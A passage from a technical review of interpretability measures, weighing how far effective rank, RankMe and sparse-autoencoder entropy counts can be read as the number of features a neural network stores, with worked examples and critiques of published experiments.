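This is an N × N matrix, so the count cannot exceed N. It has the same form as the earlier covariance matrix of uncorrelated latents, with masses in place of variances. When the two sets of shares are equal, the score equals the eigenvalue effective rank. Friedman and Dieng use the same equivalence to save computing time. Discounting a dictionary's latents by their inner products therefore turns F back into a spectral count, which is 2 for the pentagon.

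### Squared similarity

Squaring the inner products raises the limit on the count. The squared inner product of two directions equals the inner product of their projectors, dᵢdᵢᵀ and dⱼdⱼᵀ, each treated as a list of N² numbers. Projectors are symmetric, so only N(N + 1)/2 of these numbers can vary independently, and the count cannot exceed this. The limit is 3 for two neurons and 131,328 for 512. Identical directions still have a similarity of 1, so exact duplicates still count as one.

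In the pentagon, the squared inner product is 0.095 for neighbouring directions and 0.655 for the others. Each mass is 1/5, so the matrix contains these similarities divided by 5. Its eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, which gives a count of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83. That is more than the width of 2 but well below the number of features, 5.

Higher powers reduce the similarity between different directions further. The table compares three dictionaries in a plane, all with equal masses.

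| Dictionary | F | Inner product | Squared inner product | Fourth power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two orthogonal features, each split into three latents 5° apart | 6 | 2 | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.09 |
| Hundred-sided polygon | 100 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.09 |

F is higher for the split features than for the pentagon, while the squared and fourth-power counts reverse this order. However, these two counts cannot distinguish the pentagon from the hundred-sided polygon, because in a plane the squared count is at most 3 and the fourth-power count at most 5. The split features also score slightly above 2, so a value just above the width does not establish superposition.

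As the power increases, the similarity of any two latents that do not lie on the same line approaches 0, and the count approaches F. The spectral count and F are the two ends of a range. The power sets how different two directions must be to count separately, and the activations do not determine which power is right.

Latents with similar directions can also represent different features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* studies an autoencoder that chooses latents one at a time, and finds that its dictionary can contain latents with closely aligned directions as long as they do not fire on the same input. A similarity count would discount these latents even if they represented different properties. It would also count only one feature for the neuron that stores f₁ − f₂, because opposite directions have a squared inner product of 1, although a ReLU decoder can recover both features when they are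 rare.

### Testing a similarity count on real dictionaries

Researchers can compute the order-2 count without eigenvalues, from the masses and directions they already have. It is one over the sum of pᵢpⱼkᵢⱼ² over all pairs of latents, including each latent paired with itself.

A trained dictionary can be compared with one of the same size whose directions are random. For two random unit vectors in N dimensions, the squared inner product averages 1/N and its square averages 3/(N(N + 2)). The Pythia-70M dictionaries have 32,768 latents with unequal masses and a width of 512. A random dictionary of that size with equal masses would have an order-2 count of about 504 using inner products and about 24,000 using squared inner products. If a trained dictionary with equal masses had a much lower count using squared inner products, that would indicate many near-duplicates or opposite pairs. If the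 trained dictionary's masses are unequal, the random one should use the same masses.

No one appears to have tested such a count on a trained dictionary. The closest work is *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which measures the directions in released dictionaries from five model families and compares them with controls of the same shape. It uses no activations, so it has no masses from which to compute an effective number of latents in use. One of its geometric scores, the leverage of a direction, always sums to N over the dictionary. Controls matter because the average leverage therefore depends only on the dictionary's shape.

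Tests on other kinds of data suggest that the Vendi Score is useful for comparing datasets. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, evaluated 21 diversity measures on simulated points and on sentences from Wikipedia. They built sets of five datasets that differed in the number, evenness or separation of their groups, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. In the simulated data, the order-1 Vendi Score had a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the true order for all three properties. For the Wikipedia sentences, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure. The benchmark checked only the order of the scores, so it does not show that a Vendi Score of 50 corresponds to 50 groups.

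## Whether a higher count means more features

Every count except order 0 depends on evenness as well as on the number of items, so it can rise when a layer gains no features, and even when it loses one. Researchers nevertheless often take a rising count as a sign of a richer representation and a falling one as a sign of lost features.

Suppose a layer stores four uncorrelated features in orthogonal directions, and one of them has much more variance than the others. The table shows the spectral counts before and after a change to that feature.

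| Variances of the features | Participation ratio | Eigenvalue effective rank | Singular-value effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 3.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (the strongest feature weakens) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 (the strongest feature disappears) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the strongest feature weakens, all three counts rise, although the layer still has the same four features. When that feature disappears, the participation ratio and the eigenvalue effective rank still rise, but the singular-value effective rank falls. Adding a strong fourth feature to a layer with three equal ones would therefore lower its participation ratio.

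Comparing counts at several orders can help distinguish an increase in the number of features from a weakening of the strongest one. Splitting every feature into two equal ones doubles the count at every order. Weakening only the strongest feature leaves the count unchanged at order 0, multiplies it by 1.56 at order 1 and doubles it at order 2.

In a trained layer, small variations usually make every eigenvalue non-zero, so the rank equals the layer's width throughout training. A spectral count can then change only if the eigenvalues become more or less even.

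### Fine-tuning on eight examples

Wang tested the common reading by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a collection of instructions with answers. One group of runs, the healthy ones, used ordinary settings. A second group cycled through the same eight examples, a third used a learning rate 15 times higher with no warm-up, and a fourth used only one category of question. Each group had three runs of 1,000 steps with different random seeds. Wang measured the loss on 256 held-out texts and computed the counts from their last-layer token vectors, rescaled to the same length.

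| Training | Held-out loss | Eigenvalue effective rank | Centred RankMe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 2.53 | 175 | 813 |
| Eight examples | 4.43 | 329 | 878 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.15 | 183 | below healthy |
| One category of question | 2.59 | 179 | 816 |

The model trained on only eight examples was by far the worst. Its loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 84, compared with 13 for the healthy model. It also had the highest value of both counts, so anyone choosing a model by either count would have picked it.

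The high learning rate also damaged the model, but centred RankMe fell, by 3.6 times the pooled standard deviation across seeds. The eigenvalue effective rank rose slightly, within the variation between seeds. Centring alone could change whether RankMe rose or fell. In further runs that switched to the high learning rate after 300 healthy steps, centred RankMe fell for all three seeds, while uncentred RankMe rose for two of them.

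Wang attributes the rise in the eight-example runs to variance spreading from the dominant direction into the others. The largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 13.1% to 9.1%.

That drop accounts for only a small part of the rise. The pretrained model had an eigenvalue effective rank of 192, and its largest direction had the same 13.1% share of the variance. By the earlier formula for a list divided into two groups, the model's other directions had an effective number of about 271. If that number had stayed the same, the drop in the largest direction's share would have raised the effective rank only to about 221. An effective rank of 329 requires an effective number of about 420 among the other directions, so most of the rise came from variance spreading more evenly among them.

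The covariance matrix kept its full rank of 1,024 throughout, so the number of directions in use did not change. The spectrum alone can't show whether the model gained or lost features. To find out, researchers could train decoders on the activations from before and after the damage to read a fixed list of labelled properties, such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic.

Another set of runs shows why a small rise in RankMe is hard to interpret. Wang trained the model on Dolly for 300 steps, then switched it to grade-school maths problems at eight times the usual learning rate. The loss on held-out maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while the loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98. Both versions of RankMe rose slightly, which could equally reflect the new skill or the damage to the old one.

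Wang also tested whether spectral measurements could give early warning of damage. An alarm triggered by a rise or fall in the measurements went off within 60 steps for every kind of damage, and the direction of the change helped identify the kind. But the alarm preceded a clear rise in held-out loss in only one of nine tests, by 10 steps, and it went off in all three healthy runs used for testing.

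Wang notes that all the results come from one small model and that the upward result comes from one kind of damage. Wang used held-out loss as a proxy for the model's abilities instead of measuring them directly. Wang does not count the single-category runs as damaged, because their loss rose by only 2.2%. The paper does not claim to explain why repeating eight examples spreads the variance.

### RankMe as a quality score

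The expectation that damage lowers the count comes from computer vision. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 image models with five self-supervised methods, which need no labels. These methods typically train a network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image. A common failure is dimensional collapse, in which the vectors occupy only a few dimensions.

Within each method, models with a higher RankMe generally classified images better, including images from datasets they had not trained on. When the researchers used RankMe to choose training settings, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, was on average less than half a percentage point lower than when they used labelled validation data. A low count is a useful warning in this setting because collapse is a common way for training to fail, but Wang's eight-example runs failed in a different way.

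Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Their theoretical argument is that a linear classifier cannot raise the rank of its input by more than one, so low-rank vectors limit how well it can fit many classes. That argument applies to the order-0 rank, not directly to RankMe. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The singular-value effective rank is only 1.06, but a linear classifier can multiply the weak coordinate by 100 and use both. Noise or a penalty on large weights may make this difficult in practice. The support for RankMe is therefore mainly experimental.

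The relationship is weaker in language models. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings. They computed the singular-value effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Models with higher rank tended to have lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving the loss, and keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised the rank but worsened the loss. The effective rank of the final-layer activations varied less and did not reliably predict performance either.

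A model can also improve while its count falls. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* followed the eigenvalue effective rank through the training of two model families. The count collapsed briefly at the start, grew two- to threefold and then fell. The models' word predictions matched short-phrase frequencies in the training data most closely near the end of the growth phase, but most of the improvement on factual questions came while the count was falling. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found a similar rise and fall, and the values were lowest in a model trained on formal logical derivations before ordinary text.

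The fall in the count does not show that the models dropped features. In Pythia-1B, keeping only the ten largest principal directions cut accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten left it at 85%. So the weaker directions held most of the information needed to answer the questions. The count falls when variance shifts towards the strong directions, but the weaker ones may still hold their information.

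Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also lowered the count. After training, the model was more likely to solve a maths problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. The researchers interpret this as a narrower range of solutions. They would need decoders for the features behind the missing solutions to test whether those features had disappeared or the model just used them less often.

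### A new dictionary for every network

Unlike the spectral counts, the dictionary entropy count F can also change in its order-0 value, because new latents can come into use. But researchers usually train a new autoencoder for each network they compare, so a difference in F can come from the features, from how evenly the networks use them, or from the autoencoders.

Autoencoders trained on the same network can differ considerably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared about 30% of their latents. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the type that Bereska and colleagues use, were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones.

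In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The latents that almost never reappeared fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mattered much less for reconstruction. F gives little weight to rarely used latents, so it may vary less between seeds than the list of latents does. Researchers can check this by training several autoencoders on the same network and measuring how much F varies.

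Researchers could also train a single autoencoder on activations from both networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest this as future work for comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks. With a shared dictionary, researchers could see whether a change in F comes from latents that only one network uses or from different masses on the same latents. If the activations differ in scale, researchers should first rescale them to the same average length, because shrinkage makes F depend on scale.

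### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Bereska and colleagues used it when training networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the earlier odd-or-even task with groups of four bits. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, F fell steadily, by up to half, with the largest drops in narrow networks.

The researchers suggest that dropout makes a network store each feature across several neurons, so that the feature survives when some of them are off. These copies take up capacity, leaving room for fewer features. The effect is stronger in narrow networks, which fits this explanation.

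A less even spread of mass across the latents could produce the same drop. If 12 latents have equal masses, F is 12. If one holds 54% of the mass and the other 11 share the rest equally, F falls to 6, although all 12 are still in use. Dropout may also make the activations smaller, which can lower F through shrinkage.

Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some networks may have failed to learn features that the task requires, whether or not they stored redundant copies. Because the input bits are known, researchers could train decoders on the hidden layer to read each bit and the parity of each group. If the capacity explanation is right, fewer of these properties should be readable at high dropout rates, even among networks with similar accuracy. Deleting neurons one at a time would show whether the remaining features have redundant copies.

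### Learning modular arithmetic

Some networks fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones, and then begin to generalise quite suddenly. This is called grokking. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise.

The researchers compared F with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's complexity that is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The two had a correlation of 0.908 during training. The researchers interpret this as the network first storing many separate input–output pairs, then replacing them with a compact representation of the rule.

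The correlation is weak evidence for this, because two quantities that both decline during training can be strongly correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, a straight-line decline and a single sudden drop 60% of the way through have a correlation of 0.85. Similarly, the local learning coefficient declined smoothly after an early rise, while F dropped suddenly. The result also comes from a single training run. A better test would repeat the run with several seeds and correlate the changes between successive checkpoints.

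The timing of the drop is more informative, but a change in evenness could explain it too. The network might keep the memorised pairs while activation for the general rule grows and makes up most of the total. F would then fall before the network discarded anything. An autoencoder trained on activations from all the checkpoints together could separate the two explanations. If the network replaces its stored pairs, their latents should stop firing on the training examples at the transition. If only the evenness changes, those latents should keep firing with similar strength but make up a smaller share of the total.

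### Compressed algorithmic tasks

In the earlier networks that reverse or sort sequences, F fell along with the number of dimensions N under strong compression and never rose clearly above N. Bereska and colleagues attribute this to a lack of sparsity in the features.

The autoencoder could also be keeping F close to N. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity to separate overlapping directions. If many features are active on every input, an autoencoder may find only about one direction per dimension, however many features the network stores. F would then reflect the width rather than the number of features. The network may also use its features unevenly, in which case the F of about 12 for reversing sequences could come from more than 12 features with unequal masses.

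Performance collapsed when the compressed networks had fewer than F dimensions, which supports the researchers' explanation with evidence from outside the autoencoder. But the researchers trained these networks to copy the original network's internal activations as well as its outputs. A network may fail to do both even when it has enough dimensions for the task alone.

The original networks come from compiled programs, so their internal variables are known. Researchers could train decoders for these variables at each width and check whether the number they can decode follows F. They could also make some input symbols very rare. If the lack of sparsity prevents superposition, the network should then store more decodable variables than it has dimensions.

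### Adversarial training

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed that interference between overlapping features makes networks vulnerable to such changes. If so, adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs, should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of different widths, training a separate autoencoder for each layer.

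F rose in some networks and fell in others. It as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 hidden neurons or filters lost effective features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the later ones.

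The researchers distinguish two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy for the network's capacity, and the network adds defensive features. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is narrow, and it keeps fewer features, which may overlap less. This account does not explain all their results. In some networks, mild adversarial training raised F, but stronger training lowered it below its starting value. Two-class networks sometimes had lower counts than three-class ones.

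A change in how evenly the latents are active could shift F by this much in either direction. F is 8.7 when one of 20 latents holds half of the mass and the others share the rest equally, and it rises to 20 when all 20 are equally active. A two-class network might initially depend on one dominant feature, and adversarial training might make it use its existing features more evenly. In a ten-class network, the same training might concentrate activation on the few features that are hardest to disrupt.

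Dictionary size could contribute to the effect of width. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the layer had neurons, so F could be at most 32 in a layer of 8 neurons and 2,048 in a layer of 512. If F in the narrow layers was already near its limit, it had little room to rise. Repeating the measurements with the same large dictionary size at every width would test this. A joint autoencoder for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks would test for evenness.

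Shi and colleagues contrast these results with work by Gorton and Lewis, who found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models. Gorton and Lewis estimated features per dimension from the sizes of the weights, and this estimate correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99. For ResNet-18, they used a different measure and found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better at the same sparsity. Better reconstruction could mean fewer features, but the activations could also have become easier to fit for another reason.

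In both sets of experiments on trained image networks, the number of features is inferred from an autoencoder's behavior. A more direct test could use generated images with known properties, such as the position, slant and thickness of each stroke in a digit. Researchers could train the same class of decoders on the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, then compare how many of these properties the decoders can recover from each.
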